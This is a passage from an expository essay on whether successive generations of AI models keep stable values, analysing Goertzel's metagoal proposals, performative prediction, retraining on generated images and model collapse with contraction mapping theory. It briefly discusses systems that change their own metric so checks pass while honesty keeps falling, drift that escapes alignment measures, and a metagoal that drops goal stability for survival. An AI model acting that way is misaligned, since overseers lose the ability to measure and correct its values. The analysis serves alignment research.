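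Choosing a different metric would not make the process a contraction. A system that has come to rest at 1 or 4 stays there, so the process has at least two fixed points, and a contraction can have only one. The process also has many stable distributions. For example, a population with 30% of its systems at 1 and 70% at 4 would stay that way.

Mathematicians have studied maps with shrinking steps separately from contractions. *Perimetric Contractions and Their Iterates in Complete $b$-Metric Spaces* (2026) calls such a map a graphic or orbital contraction. The condition is that, for some q below 1 and every point v,

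d(T(v), T(T(v))) ≤ q · d(v, T(v))

Every contraction satisfies this condition, because it shrinks the distance between every pair of points, including v and T(v). Perfect copying also satisfies it, since all its steps have length zero, but it is not a contraction.

Banach's proof needs only this weaker condition to show that a lineage is Cauchy, so in a complete space every lineage still converges. But the limit may not be a fixed point. For example, if T halves every number above 0 and up to 1, and sends 0 to 1, then a lineage that starts at 1 takes steps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on towards 0, which is not a fixed point. If T is continuous, every lineage converges to a fixed point, though different lineages may converge to different ones. *An Entourage Approach to the Contraction Principle in Uniform Spaces* (2013) calls a map a weakly Picard operator if every lineage converges to a fixed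 point, and a Picard operator if all lineages converge to the same one.

### Which guarantee preserves values

Shrinking steps are the more suitable guarantee for someone who wants to preserve a model's values. If the first change has size s and each later change is at most c times the one before, with c < 1, the changes add up to at most s/(1 − c). With a first change of 0.1 and c = 0.5, the lineage stays within 0.2 of where it began. Lineages with different values can each stay near their own starting points.

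A contraction obeys the same bound, with k in place of c, but its first step can be small only if the lineage starts near the fixed point, because that step is always at least (1 − k) times the distance to v*. In the earlier example, with T(v) = 0.8v + 0.1, a model at 2 has a successor at 1.7 even if someone wanted to keep it at 2. If Goertzel's inference were correct, his metagoal would work against preserving the original goals, because systems that started with good goals and systems that started with bad ones would end up with the same distribution of goals.

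Shrinking steps also preserve faults, so someone who distrusted the first model would prefer a contraction, provided its fixed point was a good one.

The metagoal also does not limit the first change. With c = 0.5, a system that changed its goals by 10 in the first interval could then change them by nearly 5, then 2.5 and so on, and end up almost 20 away from where it began. A limit on the first change, or on the total distance from the original goals, would fix this.

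### Friction without a spring

Goertzel accepts that random events will keep disturbing the system's goals, but he expects the changes to shrink to a small, steady size. He compares the system to a damped oscillator that receives random kicks, such as a weight on a spring moving through oil. The oil slows the weight, and the spring pulls it back to its resting position. The metagoal acts only like the oil, making each change smaller than the last without pulling the goals back to any particular place.

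Suppose each change is half the previous one plus a random push of 0.1, up or down. No change is much larger than 0.2, so the changes stay small, as he expects. But each push eventually moves the goals by 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + ..., or 0.2 in all, and only a push the other way reverses it. After 100 generations the goals will typically be about 2 from where they began, and after 10,000 generations about 20. The goals therefore have no stable distribution, even though the sizes of the changes do.

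If the process did contract on average, the rest of the argument would be sound. Suppose a laboratory picks one of several training recipes at random for each generation. *Weakly contractive iterated function systems and beyond* (2020) calls such a system average contractive if the probability-weighted average of the recipes' Lipschitz constants is below 1. For example, if half the rounds have a constant of 0.5 and the other half 1.3, the average is 0.9. On a complete space there is then exactly one distribution that a further round leaves unchanged, and repeated rounds converge to it. *Shaping of invariant measures of iterated function systems* (2026) obtains a result of this kind by applying Banach's theorem to the space of distributions with the Wasserstein distance.

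Suppose, for example, that the predecessor has a weight of 0.8 in the weighted model and that a coin toss in each generation sets the specification to 0 or 1. No lineage settles, but in the long run each lineage's values average 0.5 and typically lie about 0.17 away from that average. The weight of 0.2 on the specification acts as the spring, pulling the values back toward 0.5.

Goertzel's stable distribution covers the system's whole state, including its memory, because he holds that goals largely determine how the system behaves. But a system that keeps learning would be in a new state after every interval even if its goals had stopped changing, so at most the distribution of its goals could be stable.

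### Metagoals and metrics that change

In a second version, Goertzel lets the system modify the metagoal too. The new metagoal requires changes in both the goals and the metagoal itself to shrink by the factor c each time. He argues that this makes contraction on average more plausible, because the rules that keep the goals stable cannot drift far either. This argument has the same gap as the first, since it still concerns changes within one system.

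It also has a new weakness, because he treats c as fixed even though c is part of the metagoal, which the system can now change. Suppose c rises from 0.5 to 0.75, then to 0.875 and so on, halving its distance from 1 in every generation. These changes in c shrink as fast as the rule requires. But if each change in the goals is c times the last, the changes in the goals never fall below 0.28 of the first one, because 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.875 × ... is about 0.289. If the goals kept moving in the same direction, after 100 generations they would have moved about 30 times as far as they did in the first step, and they would never stop moving.

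In the most flexible version, the system can also change the metric, since a smarter AGI would probably find better ways to compare goals. The system uses its current metric to measure changes in its goals, its metagoal and the metric itself. To analyse this, Goertzel imagines a fixed "super-metric" on all three together, which the system doesn't use. He suggests that the system's conditions, translated into the super-metric, would make the changes shrink by that measure too.

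The translation can fail. Suppose a system's goals consist of a level of honesty and a level of helpfulness, and its metric adds the change in helpfulness to w times the change in honesty. Honesty falls by 1 in every generation, while the changes in helpfulness are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. The weight w starts at 1, and the system halves it each time. At the first check, the latest change measures 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the one before it 1 + 1 = 2, a ratio of 0.75. Both numbers halve at each later check, so the ratio stays at 0.75. Each change in w is half the previous one, and the metagoal need not change at all. The system therefore meets every condition with c = 0.8, even though its honesty keeps falling forever. Under a super-metric that gave honesty a fixed positive weight, the steps would never shrink to zero.

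Goertzel warns that this version could fail if the changes in the metric do not shrink quickly enough. In the example they do shrink quickly, but the metric stops measuring the change that matters.

He also describes a metagoal for "moderated goal evolution", which aims to limit the pace of change rather than keep goals stable. The system estimates how far its goals could plausibly vary over an interval and moves that estimate toward a target, again shrinking the gap by a factor c each time. Goertzel accepts that the goals themselves may still change radically over time. Another set of metagoals uses Schauder's theorem instead of contraction. This theorem, the infinite-dimensional version of Brouwer's, guarantees that a fixed point exists but not that it is unique.

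### Where the argument could fail

Goertzel lists seven things that could stop the basic metagoal from producing a contraction:

- The system devotes too little effort to the metagoal.
- Disturbances from the environment enlarge differences faster than the metagoal reduces them.
- Rare but extreme events dominate the average.
- The metric misses important differences.
- Small differences in the system's state lead to sudden jumps.
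- The system has several stable states, or cycles between them.
- Learning and self-modification gradually weaken the metagoal's influence.

Some of these complications are serious on their own. If a round of training halves differences 99% of the time but multiplies them by 100 the other 1%, the average multiplier is about 1.5, so the process does not contract on average. In the earlier example, a poor metric missed a hidden trait that doubled each generation, and the tests registered convergence. But the list treats several stable states as a complication that some systems might have. The two lineages that stay 3 apart have different stable states even though they obey the metagoal exactly, with no noise and a good metric.

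Goertzel calls his proofs rough sketches. He aims to make stable goals more likely, not to guarantee them, and he recommends experiments on existing systems. He also expects real AGIs to combine several metagoals. In one such combination, a system whose survival or growth seemed impossible under either stable or slowly changing goals could set both aside and modify itself more freely. The protection would then lapse when keeping the original goals would do the system the most harm.

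*Alignment as a Dynamic Process* makes a related proposal for AIs whose aims change during their lifetime. It argues that designers should look for a "meta-function" that guides those aims to an equilibrium. It also requires the resulting behaviour to match human values, whereas a metagoal about the size of changes does not.

No one appears to have published a proof of the missing step in either of Goertzel's texts, or a detailed critique. Some of his later work does start from a condition on pairs of states. Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, describe a chatbot design based on an earlier framework called MetaMo. A state combines the agent's goals with settings such as arousal and focus, and F is the map that updates it. The framework requires that for any two states x and y,

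d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y) + ε, with c below 1

The extra term ε allows for a fixed amount of error. Two agents that go through the same updates end up within about ε/(1 − c) of each other, by the same sum that bounds the lag behind a moving fixed point. The condition does not guarantee a fixed point. For example, if F sends every number above 0 to −0.1 and all other numbers to 0.1, the condition holds with c = 0 and ε = 0.2, but the agent alternates between −0.1 and 0.1 forever.

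Mikeda and Goertzel's design limits abrupt changes by blending the old state with a proposed new one:

new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × proposed state

Blending alone doesn't guarantee a contraction, because the proposal depends on the old state. If two old states lead to proposals 1.5 times as far apart as the states themselves, and α is 0.2, the new states can be 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1 times as far apart as the old ones. Mikeda and Goertzel treat the contraction condition as a design requirement, and acknowledge that they have not completed the mathematical link between it and the rule their agent uses to score possible actions.

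## Retraining procedures proved to be contractions

Researchers have proved that a few simple kinds of retraining are contractions, given assumptions about the data and the training method. Two of these proofs concern models that influence the data their successors learn from, so they are closer to successor training than Goertzel's arguments are. These models predict loan defaults or generate pictures.

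### Models that change their own data

A bank that predicts a loan applicant is likely to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Applicants may also work out which features the bank's model uses and change them, for instance by closing some credit lines. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative because they influence the outcomes they predict.

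A model here is a list of parameters, θ. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that the bank sees once it uses the model θ. To retrain, the bank finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(θ), where the loss measures how badly a model does on one applicant. These parameters are the next model, T(θ). The theorem uses three numbers:

- **ε, the sensitivity**, limits how strongly a model affects the data. For any two models θ and φ, the Wasserstein distance between D(θ) and D(φ) is at most ε times the distance between θ and φ.
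- **β, the smoothness**, limits how abruptly the slope of the loss changes. If the parameters or the data move by some distance, the slope changes by at most β times that distance.
- **γ, the strong convexity**, is the least curvature of the loss. If γ is above 0, the loss is shaped like a bowl, and the slope at any point is at least γ times the distance from the bottom.

Take two models, θ and φ, and their successors, T(θ) and T(φ). Their data differ by at most ε · d(θ, φ). On φ's data, the average loss has its lowest point at T(φ), so the slope there is zero. Replacing φ's data with θ's changes the slope at T(φ) by at most β times the difference in the data, which is βε · d(θ, φ). But on θ's data the bottom of the bowl is at T(θ), so the slope at T(φ) is at least γ times the distance between the two successors. Therefore

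γ · d(T(θ), T(φ)) ≤ βε · d(θ, φ)

d(T(θ), T(φ)) ≤ (εβ/γ) · d(θ, φ)

(The slope may not be zero if the best parameters lie at the edge of the permitted range. The proof in the paper uses an inequality that covers this case too.)

T is therefore a contraction if ε is below γ/β. The other conditions of Banach's theorem also hold. The permitted parameters form a closed set, so the space is complete, and retraining always chooses a model from that set. D does not change over time, so every round uses the same T. Retraining then converges to the same model from any starting point. Perdomo and colleagues call this model performatively stable because it is the best model for the data it produces, though another model might do better on its own data.

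The bank can increase γ by adding a penalty for large parameters, which pulls every successor towards zero regardless of its predecessor. But β is never smaller than γ, so the constant εβ/γ is never below ε. If ε is 1 or more, no penalty can make the theorem apply.

### When an assumption fails

Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each assumption, all with a single parameter.

Suppose the loss is (y − θ)² and the outcome y is always 1 + εθ. The best successor predicts that outcome exactly, so T(θ) = 1 + εθ. Since β equals γ here, the condition is that ε is below 1. With ε = 0.5, a lineage that starts at 0 goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. With ε = 1, it goes to 1, 2, 3 and so on, and there is no fixed point. With ε = 2, there is a fixed point at −1, but the lineage goes to 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, moving further from it each time.

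Without strong convexity, retraining can fail however small ε is. Suppose the loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is ε times the current model's θ. The loss is a straight line in θ, so its minimum is at one end of the range. If the current model is above 0, the next one is −1, the one after that is 1, and they alternate for ever. A tiny change in the data can reverse the line's slope and move the best model from one end to the other.

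Retraining can also fail to converge if the loss has a corner, where its slope jumps. In Perdomo and colleagues' example, a steep loss with a corner and a mild pull towards 1 make successive models alternate between 2 and −1/(2ε), which is −5 when ε = 0.1. Finally, the sensitivity may have no limit. If the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise, successive models predict 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

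These examples show that no assumption can be dropped, but a lineage that violates one may still converge. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank using real records of 18,357 people, and let the simulated people alter three of their ten features to look less risky. Here γ was about 0.054 and β was at least 2, so the theorem covers only values of ε below about 0.027. Of the values they tried, only 0.01 was that small. Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged for large ones.

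A bank can also take one small training step per round instead of finding the best model each time. This procedure is also a contraction, but the proof requires a smaller ε. None of the simulated values of ε met that requirement, but the procedure still converged for the small ones.

With limited data, the theorem guarantees only that a lineage gets close to the stable model and stays there, and only if ε is below half of γ/β. The data the proof requires grows quickly as the permitted distance from the stable model shrinks. With ten features and one outcome per person, halving that distance multiplies the number of people needed by about 2¹¹, or 2,048.

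No one seems to know ε for a real system. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* and say they know of no study that has recorded D by deploying a series of models in the real world. Such a study could be expensive or even unethical, and it would cover only the models that people tried. Researchers instead invent the distributions or alter real data by a formula.

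The standard theory also assumes that the data depend only on the latest model. The survey describes a "stateful" version in which new data depend on the old data as well. This seems to describe text on the web better, since the output of old models remains there after newer ones replace them. In the stateful version, a stable point is a pair of a model and a data distribution, where the model leaves the distribution unchanged and is the best model for it.

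### Distances between predictions

Perdomo and colleagues' theorem requires a strongly convex loss, so it does not apply to neural networks, whose loss is not convex in the weights. A strongly convex loss has only one lowest point, but a network's loss has several, because swapping neurons within a layer does not change the network's outputs.

Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, get round this by measuring the distance between the models' predictions instead of their weights. The squared error is strongly convex in the predictions, even when it is not in the weights. They prove that each round of retraining multiplies the distance between two models' predictions by at most

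√(Cε) · M/γ

so retraining is a contraction if this number is below 1. Here γ is the curvature of the loss in the predictions, and M is the steepest slope that the loss can have. C limits how much larger the squared distance between two models can be on the original data than on the data that some model produces.

This ε measures sensitivity with the χ² divergence instead of the Wasserstein distance. The χ² divergence between two distributions is the squared difference between the probabilities they give each outcome, divided by one of the two probabilities and summed over all outcomes. The theorem requires the divergence to be at most ε times the squared distance between the models. This rules out some cases that the Wasserstein distance allows, since the divergence can be infinite if one distribution includes outcomes that the other excludes. The change was necessary because, as Mofakhami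 and colleagues show, a lineage can alternate between two models for ever under a Wasserstein condition, however small ε is.

One example is a bank whose rejected applicants apply again. The model predicts a risk for each applicant, and the bank rejects that applicant with a probability equal to the risk plus a fixed amount r. A rejected applicant returns with new features, drawn at random from the original population. The constant is (1 − r)/r, which is below 1 if r is above 0.5. With r = 0.9 it is about 0.11. At least 90% of applicants are then rejected whatever the model predicts, so the model has little influence on the data.

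The theorem also requires that the average of any two possible models be a possible model, which is not true of networks of a fixed size. For them, Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result with twice the constant, so r must be above 2/3. The lineage then converges only to a region around the stable model, and the region is smaller if the networks can approximate the ideal predictions more closely. Simulations with a network of six hidden neurons agreed with the theory, which predicts convergence for r = 0.7 and 0.9 and makes no prediction for 0.1 and 0.4.

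### Image generators trained on their own pictures

In the second case, the models generate the data themselves. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) studies a model that learns from real images, generates new ones, and then trains again on both. Each round uses all the same real images plus λ synthetic images for every real one, so λ = 0.25 means one synthetic image for every four real ones. Training starts from the current weights and moves them to the nearest local maximum of the probability the model gives the training images.

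Let θ* be the model in its class that best fits the real images. If data are unlimited, θ* is a fixed point of retraining. No model fits θ*'s own images better than θ* does, so θ* is also the best fit to a mixture of real images and its own.

When a model is slightly away from θ*, the real images pull its successor towards θ*, and the images the model generated pull the successor towards the model's current values. If real and synthetic images pull equally strongly per image, the successor's gap from θ* is λ/(1 + λ) times the model's gap. This is the weighted model from earlier, with the predecessor's weight equal to the share of synthetic images. With λ = 0.25, the multiplier is 0.2.

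The pulls may differ in strength, and three more quantities limit the difference:

- **α** is the least curvature of the fit to the real images at θ*. The larger α is, the faster the fit worsens as the weights move away from θ*, and the harder the real images pull.
- **ε** is the Wasserstein distance between the real images and the images that θ* generates. It measures how imperfect the best possible model is, and has nothing to do with the sensitivity in performative prediction.
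- **L** limits how much the curvature can change between one image and another, per unit of distance between them.

The curvature for θ*'s own images therefore differs from the curvature for the real ones by at most Lε, so a synthetic image pulls at most 1 + Lε/α times as hard as a real one. Bertrand and colleagues prove that retraining is stable near θ* if

λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

The stated conclusion has 1 in place of 1/2, but the proof requires 1/2. If q is the left-hand side, each round multiplies a small gap by at most q/(1 − q).

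Suppose α = 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.1. With λ = 0.25, q is 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3, so the condition holds and the multiplier is at most 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If λ rises to 0.5, q is 0.6 and the limit on the multiplier is 1.5, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Even if the best model were perfect (ε = 0), the theorem would require λ to be below 1/2, which means real images would have to make up more than two-thirds of the mixture.

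The process can converge even when the condition fails. Suppose a model has one parameter, the average of a bell curve whose spread is known, and half of its data are synthetic. Then λ = 1 and q = 1, but each round halves the gap. For any model with one parameter, the exact multiplier is λs/(1 + λs), where s is the strength of the synthetic pull relative to the real one, and this is below 1 however large λ is. The proof gives a stricter condition because it uses the sum q + q² + q³ + ..., while the exact multiplier corresponds to q − q² + q³ − .... Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

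The result is local because it describes how retraining changes tiny gaps at θ* and its assumptions about curvature apply only near that point. The theorem guarantees that every model within some distance of θ* returns to it, but does not give that distance. Since training moves the weights to the nearest peak of the fit, a lineage that began near a different peak might stay there. By contrast, Perdomo and colleagues assume their conditions hold for all permitted parameters, so they can prove convergence from any starting point.

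With a limited number of images, each round adds a sampling error, and the errors accumulate as in the earlier bound for imperfect successors. Using four times as many images halves this part of the error. Bertrand and colleagues assume, without proof, that training on n images brings the weights this close to the ideal ones, and they acknowledge that the assumption is fairly strong. Their bound on the total error also grows extremely slowly with the number of rounds.

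Bertrand and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, and on 70,000 pictures of faces. After each round they measured FID, a score for how much the generated images differ from the real ones (lower is better). A diffusion model called EDM stayed stable on CIFAR-10 for every mixture from λ = 0 to λ = 1. On the faces it was stable if λ was below 0.5, but at λ = 1 the score could get steadily worse. The threshold on the faces matches the 1/2 in the theorem, but this may be a coincidence, since they did not report α, L or ε for these models. The theorem's condition excludes λ = 1, yet EDM was stable there on CIFAR-10, which again suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary.

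### Training without real data

When Bertrand and colleagues trained the image models only on their own output, every model got steadily worse. Researchers call this decline model collapse. In its extreme form, a model generates the same thing every time.

A bell curve shows how it happens. Each generation draws n samples from its curve, and the next generation takes the average and spread of those samples as its own. The estimated variance (the square of the spread) is correct on average, but chance makes it too small in some rounds and too large in others. These errors multiply, so if one round halves the variance and another increases it by half, 75% of it remains. Bertrand and colleagues prove that the expected spread shrinks by a fixed proportion each round. With 10 samples per generation, the expected spread after 100 generations is about 6% of its original size, and with 100 samples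 it is about 78%.

The lineage converges, but not because of a contraction. With unlimited samples, each generation would copy the last exactly, and k would be 1. Finite sampling adds errors that nothing corrects, so the average drifts until the spread has almost disappeared, and lineages with the same starting point usually end in different places.

Collapse also occurred in a test with data in eight clusters. After 100 rounds of retraining only on its own output, a diffusion model generated almost only points very close to the centre of each cluster. When half of the training data were real, the clusters kept their shape. Alemohammad and colleagues had earlier recommended adding fresh real data to limit collapse. Bertrand and colleagues conclude that reusing the same real data can be enough if the first model is good and the real share is large enough.

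### Comparison with language models

Both theorems assume that the previous model has limited influence on the next one and that some part of training does not depend on the previous model. For the image generators, that part is the real images. In performative prediction, it is the loss, which is the same in every round, and the data depend only weakly on the model.

A laboratory that trains language models can provide something similar by keeping a store of human text and using it in every generation. But text collected from the web may include the output of earlier models. Bertrand and colleagues point out that such output is hard to detect, so a laboratory may not know its own λ.

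The assumptions about curvature fail for language models. As explained above, their loss is not convex in the weights. Bertrand and colleagues also assume that the fit worsens in every direction away from θ*, but large networks often have directions in which the weights change and the answers do not, so α is 0 in those directions. Bertrand and colleagues' image models may well have had such directions too, and they were still often stable. Retraining can therefore be stable when this assumption fails, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

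Measuring distances between predictions does not solve the problem either. Language models usually learn from a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct next word. The steepness of this loss is 1 divided by that probability, so it is 1,000 when the probability is 0.001 and has no upper limit. M is therefore infinite unless the probabilities have a minimum above zero. The χ² divergence also grows very quickly with the length of a text. If two models had a divergence of 0.01 on each word, independently of the other words, their divergence over 1,000 words would be about 21,000. A small difference between predecessors could therefore correspond to a very large ε.

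The theorems also describe a simpler process than real training. Bertrand and colleagues' models continue from their predecessors' weights, as a laboratory does when it updates an existing model. A new generation trained from scratch could settle at a different peak. Perdomo and colleagues assume that each round finds the best possible parameters, but real training stops at an approximation. During feedback training, the new model also writes part of its own training data, which neither theorem includes.

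The most important unknown is how much the training data changes when the predecessor's values change. The earlier blackmail experiment suggests that the predecessor's share of the data is a poor guide to this.

Neither case measures values. The theorems use distances between weights or between predictions, and the experiments track default predictions and the quality of images. Even the stable image models changed in some respects. In all the mixtures, fewer of EDM's pictures resembled real ones as retraining went on, while the pictures covered more of the variety in the real data.

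## Where the fixed point lies

Banach's theorem guarantees that a contraction on a complete space has a fixed point, but its conditions concern only distances between points, not the target h, the point that stands for the values the designers want. In the running example, T(v) = 0.8v + 0.1, higher numbers mean that a model softens bad news more. If the designers want no softening, h = 0. A perfectly aligned first model starts at 0, but its successors are at 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244, and the lineage approaches 0.5, getting worse in every generation. A lineage starting at 2 also approaches 0.5, so the same training improves it.

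### Care spent on the first model

If T is a contraction everywhere, the end point is the solution of v = T(v) whatever the starting point, so a good first model cannot prevent a bad outcome. Suppose one laboratory works for years to get its first model to 0, while another releases a first model at 1, and both then use T. After ten generations their models are at about 0.446 and 0.554. The first laboratory's advantage has shrunk from 1 to 0.107, and it keeps shrinking.

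With k = 0.99, however, about half of the advantage would remain after 69 generations, so the first model could matter for longer than people usually plan ahead.

Resets like those *AGI and Lock-in* proposes would help. A laboratory that returned to the model at 0 after every third successor would never have a model above 0.244. But it would lose any abilities the later models had gained.

The more lasting remedy is to change T. If the careful laboratory noticed the problem after ten generations and changed the specification from 0.5 to 0, ten more generations would bring its models from 0.446 to about 0.05. Mistakes in a contracting process are therefore reversible, provided people notice them and can still change the process.

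### A limit on the distance from the target

The theorem does support one statement about location. The first-step bound from its proof holds for a lineage that starts anywhere, including at h. Taking h as the starting point, with no generations yet completed, gives

d(h, v*) ≤ d(h, T(h))/(1 − k)

The distance d(h, T(h)) is the error that one round of training would introduce if the predecessor were perfect. In the example it is 0.1, and dividing by 1 − k = 0.2 gives 0.5, exactly the distance from the fixed point to the target. With k = 0.99, the same one-generation error would allow a final error of up to 10.

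There is a lower limit too. By the triangle inequality, d(h, T(h)) is at most d(h, v*) + d(v*, T(h)), and the second term is at most k · d(h, v*). So

d(h, v*) ≥ d(h, T(h))/(1 + k)

The map T(v) = 0.1 − 0.8v reaches this limit. It overcorrects, so a lineage that starts at 0 goes to 0.1, 0.02, 0.084 and so on, and settles at about 0.056. If we know only that k is 0.8 and the one-generation error is 0.1, the final error could be anything from about 0.056 to 0.5. By the two limits, the fixed point is at the target only if T(h) = h, meaning that a perfectly aligned model would have a perfectly aligned successor.

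A small error after one generation can also be misleading. In the weighted model, the lineage converges to the specification s whatever the predecessor's weight, so if s is wrong by 0.5, the final error is 0.5. But the successor of a perfect model is off by only 0.1 if the predecessor's weight is 0.8. If the weight is 0.99, it is off by 0.005, which a laboratory might easily dismiss as noise.

Some mathematicians use the bound in reverse, to design a map with a fixed point where they want it. *Approximating distribution functions by iterated function systems* starts from a target distribution and looks for a contraction whose fixed point is close to it. It builds the contraction from a fixed set of simpler maps and adjusts the weight on each one. The optimisation problem is convex, so a search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. A computer can try many weights with little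 computation because it can calculate what each map does to the target, whereas a laboratory would have to train a successor for every version of the process it wanted to try.

### Measuring the one-generation error

Even in pure mathematics, people often can't calculate d(h, T(h)) exactly. *A perturbed collage theorem and its application to inverse interval integral problems* (2020) deals with cases where only an approximation is available. For an ordinary contraction, if a measured successor is within e of the true T(h), the true one-generation error is at most e larger than the measured one, and dividing by 1 − k enlarges both the measured error and e. When k is 0.8, a measured error of 0.1 with an uncertainty of 0.05 allows a final error of up to 0.75.

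A laboratory would have a more basic difficulty, because finding T(h) means training a successor from a model that already has the values h. If it had such a model, and knew it, it would have solved most of the problem. It could use its best current model, v, instead, since the triangle inequality gives

d(h, v*) ≤ d(h, v) + d(v, T(v))/(1 − k)

This needs only a real model and its real successor. For a model at 0.05, the successor is at 0.14, and the bound is 0.05 + 0.09/0.2 = 0.5, as before. But the laboratory still has to know d(h, v), how far its current model is from what people want. It could estimate this on questions where people agree about the right answer, but not for situations nobody has thought of or where people don't yet know what they want.

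The bound also needs an upper limit on k, but experiments on pairs of models give only lower limits. If the largest ratio in a laboratory's experiments were 0.8 and the true k were 0.95, a one-generation error of 0.1 would allow a final error of 2, while the laboratory would have calculated a maximum of 0.5.

Measurements may also become less reliable over time. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has published an argument that, for any fixed measure of alignment, drift may eventually take a form that the measure misses, much as a model trained against a fixed scoring system eventually exploits that system's flaws. If so, d(h, T(h)) could look small because the process had come to favour errors that the measure doesn't detect.

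The same post acknowledges that its argument seems to prove too much. The argument assumes that an aligned system is in a highly specific state, which random changes would tend to disturb. But a secretly misaligned system is also in a highly specific state, so drift should also disturb that. A contraction likewise moves every lineage away from every point except v*, whether the values at that point are good or bad. Drift alone therefore doesn't show whether v* is near h.

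### Retraining that settles in the wrong place

In performative prediction, where a model influences the data its successor learns from, researchers can calculate both the fixed point and the best point. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin. The coin has a label x, which is 1 or −1, and it lands heads with probability

1/2 + μx + εθx

The model predicts that this probability is 1/2 + θx, so a larger θ means a more confident prediction. The number μ measures how much the label reveals about the coin, and ε measures how strongly the prediction influences the coin.

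Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. When the current model is θ, the best successor for the resulting data is T(θ) = 0.2 + 0.2θ. This is a contraction with k = 0.2, and a lineage that starts at 0 goes to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, approaching the fixed point at 0.25.

A model at 0.333 has a lower average squared error than the model at 0.25, about 0.183 against 0.188, because its more confident prediction makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. But when the label is 1, it gives heads an 83% probability, and the coin lands heads only 77% of the time. Retraining closes this gap by moving the model to 0.267 and then to 0.253, away from the point with the lowest error.

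"Best" here means only that the model has the lowest error on the data it produces. The model at 0.333 achieves this by pushing the coin further. A designer who wanted to disturb the coin as little as possible would set h at 0. By that standard, both 0.25 and 0.333 would be wrong, and 0.333 would be worse despite its lower error.

The loss in the coin example is small. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show that retraining can also converge to the worst model available. In their example, the data consist of a single number z, which equals εθ when the current model is θ. A model's loss is

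−βθz + (γ/2)θ²

Let γ and β be 1, let ε be 0.8, and let θ lie between −1 and 1. If the current model is φ, then z is 0.8φ and the loss is lowest at θ = 0.8φ. So T(φ) = 0.8φ, a contraction with k = 0.8 and a fixed point at 0. But a model's loss on the data it produces is −0.8θ² + 0.5θ² = −0.3θ², which is lowest at θ = 1 and θ = −1 and highest at the fixed point.

For a lineage that starts at 1, the first few rounds are:

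| Model | Its loss on the data it produces | Its successor's loss on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.300 | −0.320 |
| 0.8 | −0.192 | −0.205 |
| 0.64 | −0.123 | −0.131 |
| 0.512 | −0.079 | −0.084 |

Each successor has a lower loss than its predecessor on the data available when it is trained. Once it is in use, the data change, and its loss on the new data is higher than its predecessor's was on the old data. A laboratory that compared each new model with the old one on existing data would record an improvement every time, even as the models moved toward the worst point.

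The fixed point is the worst model whenever ε is between γ/2β and γ/β, here between 0.5 and 1. If ε were 0.4, the loss would be 0.1θ², and 0 would be the best model. The lineage would approach 0 steadily in both cases. The gap between the best and worst models can be arbitrarily large. If θ could range from −10 to 10, the best loss would be −30, but retraining would still end at θ = 0.

Perdomo and colleagues had proved that the fixed point and the best point are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the data. In Miller's example L is 1, so the bound is 1.6. Every permitted model is within 1 of the fixed point, so the bound excludes none of them.

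Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to a person in an echo chamber, whose ideas seem right because everyone nearby repeats them. They propose estimating how each possible model would change the data, then choosing the model with the lowest loss on the data it would produce. They prove that this works efficiently when a model shifts the data by an amount proportional to its parameters. The method needs a loss that measures what people care about. For values, that would be a measure of distance from h, which a laboratory doesn't have.

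### Chains of learners

The end point can also come from assumptions that learners bring to the data. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) study chains in which each person learns a language from examples produced by the previous learner, to find out whether this process could produce features that all human languages share.

The learners are Bayesian, and all start with the same prior, which gives a probability for every possible language. Each learner updates the prior by Bayes' rule after seeing the data. It then picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities, called the posterior, and produces data for the next learner.

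Suppose, simplifying one of their examples, that there are two languages, A and B, and the prior gives A a probability of 0.7. Each teacher sends one signal, which points to the teacher's own language 80% of the time. After a signal for A, the learner's probability for A is

(0.8 × 0.7)/(0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.903

After a signal for B, it is 0.368. The learner of a teacher who speaks A therefore ends up speaking A with probability 0.8 × 0.903 + 0.2 × 0.368, or about 0.796. If the teacher speaks B, the figure is about 0.475. So if p is the probability that the teacher speaks A, the probability for the learner is

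T(p) = 0.475 + 0.321p

This is a contraction with k of about 0.32. If the first teacher certainly speaks B, the probability of speaking A rises from 0 to 0.475, 0.628, 0.677 and 0.693 over the next four learners. If the first teacher certainly speaks A, it falls from 1 to 0.796, 0.731 and 0.710 over the next three. In both chains the probability approaches 0.7, the prior probability of A.

This happens because a learner's calculation assumes that 70% of teachers speak A. If that is true, the learner's probabilities are correct on average, and 70% of learners will also speak A. Learners then receive a signal for A 62% of the time and a signal for B 38% of the time, so the share who speak A is 0.62 × 0.903 + 0.38 × 0.368 = 0.7. Griffiths and Kalish prove that the same holds for any finite set of languages and any amount of data, as long as the chain can get from every language to every other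 and does not cycle between them.

Only the probability settles. In the long run about 29% of learners still speak a different language from their teacher.

Better data would make the chain converge more slowly, but it would still end at 0.7, because the prior affects every generation while the first teacher's language affects the data only once. If the signal were right 99% of the time, k would be about 0.953, and the first teacher's influence would take 97 generations to fall below 1% of its original size, compared with 5 when the signal is right 80% of the time.

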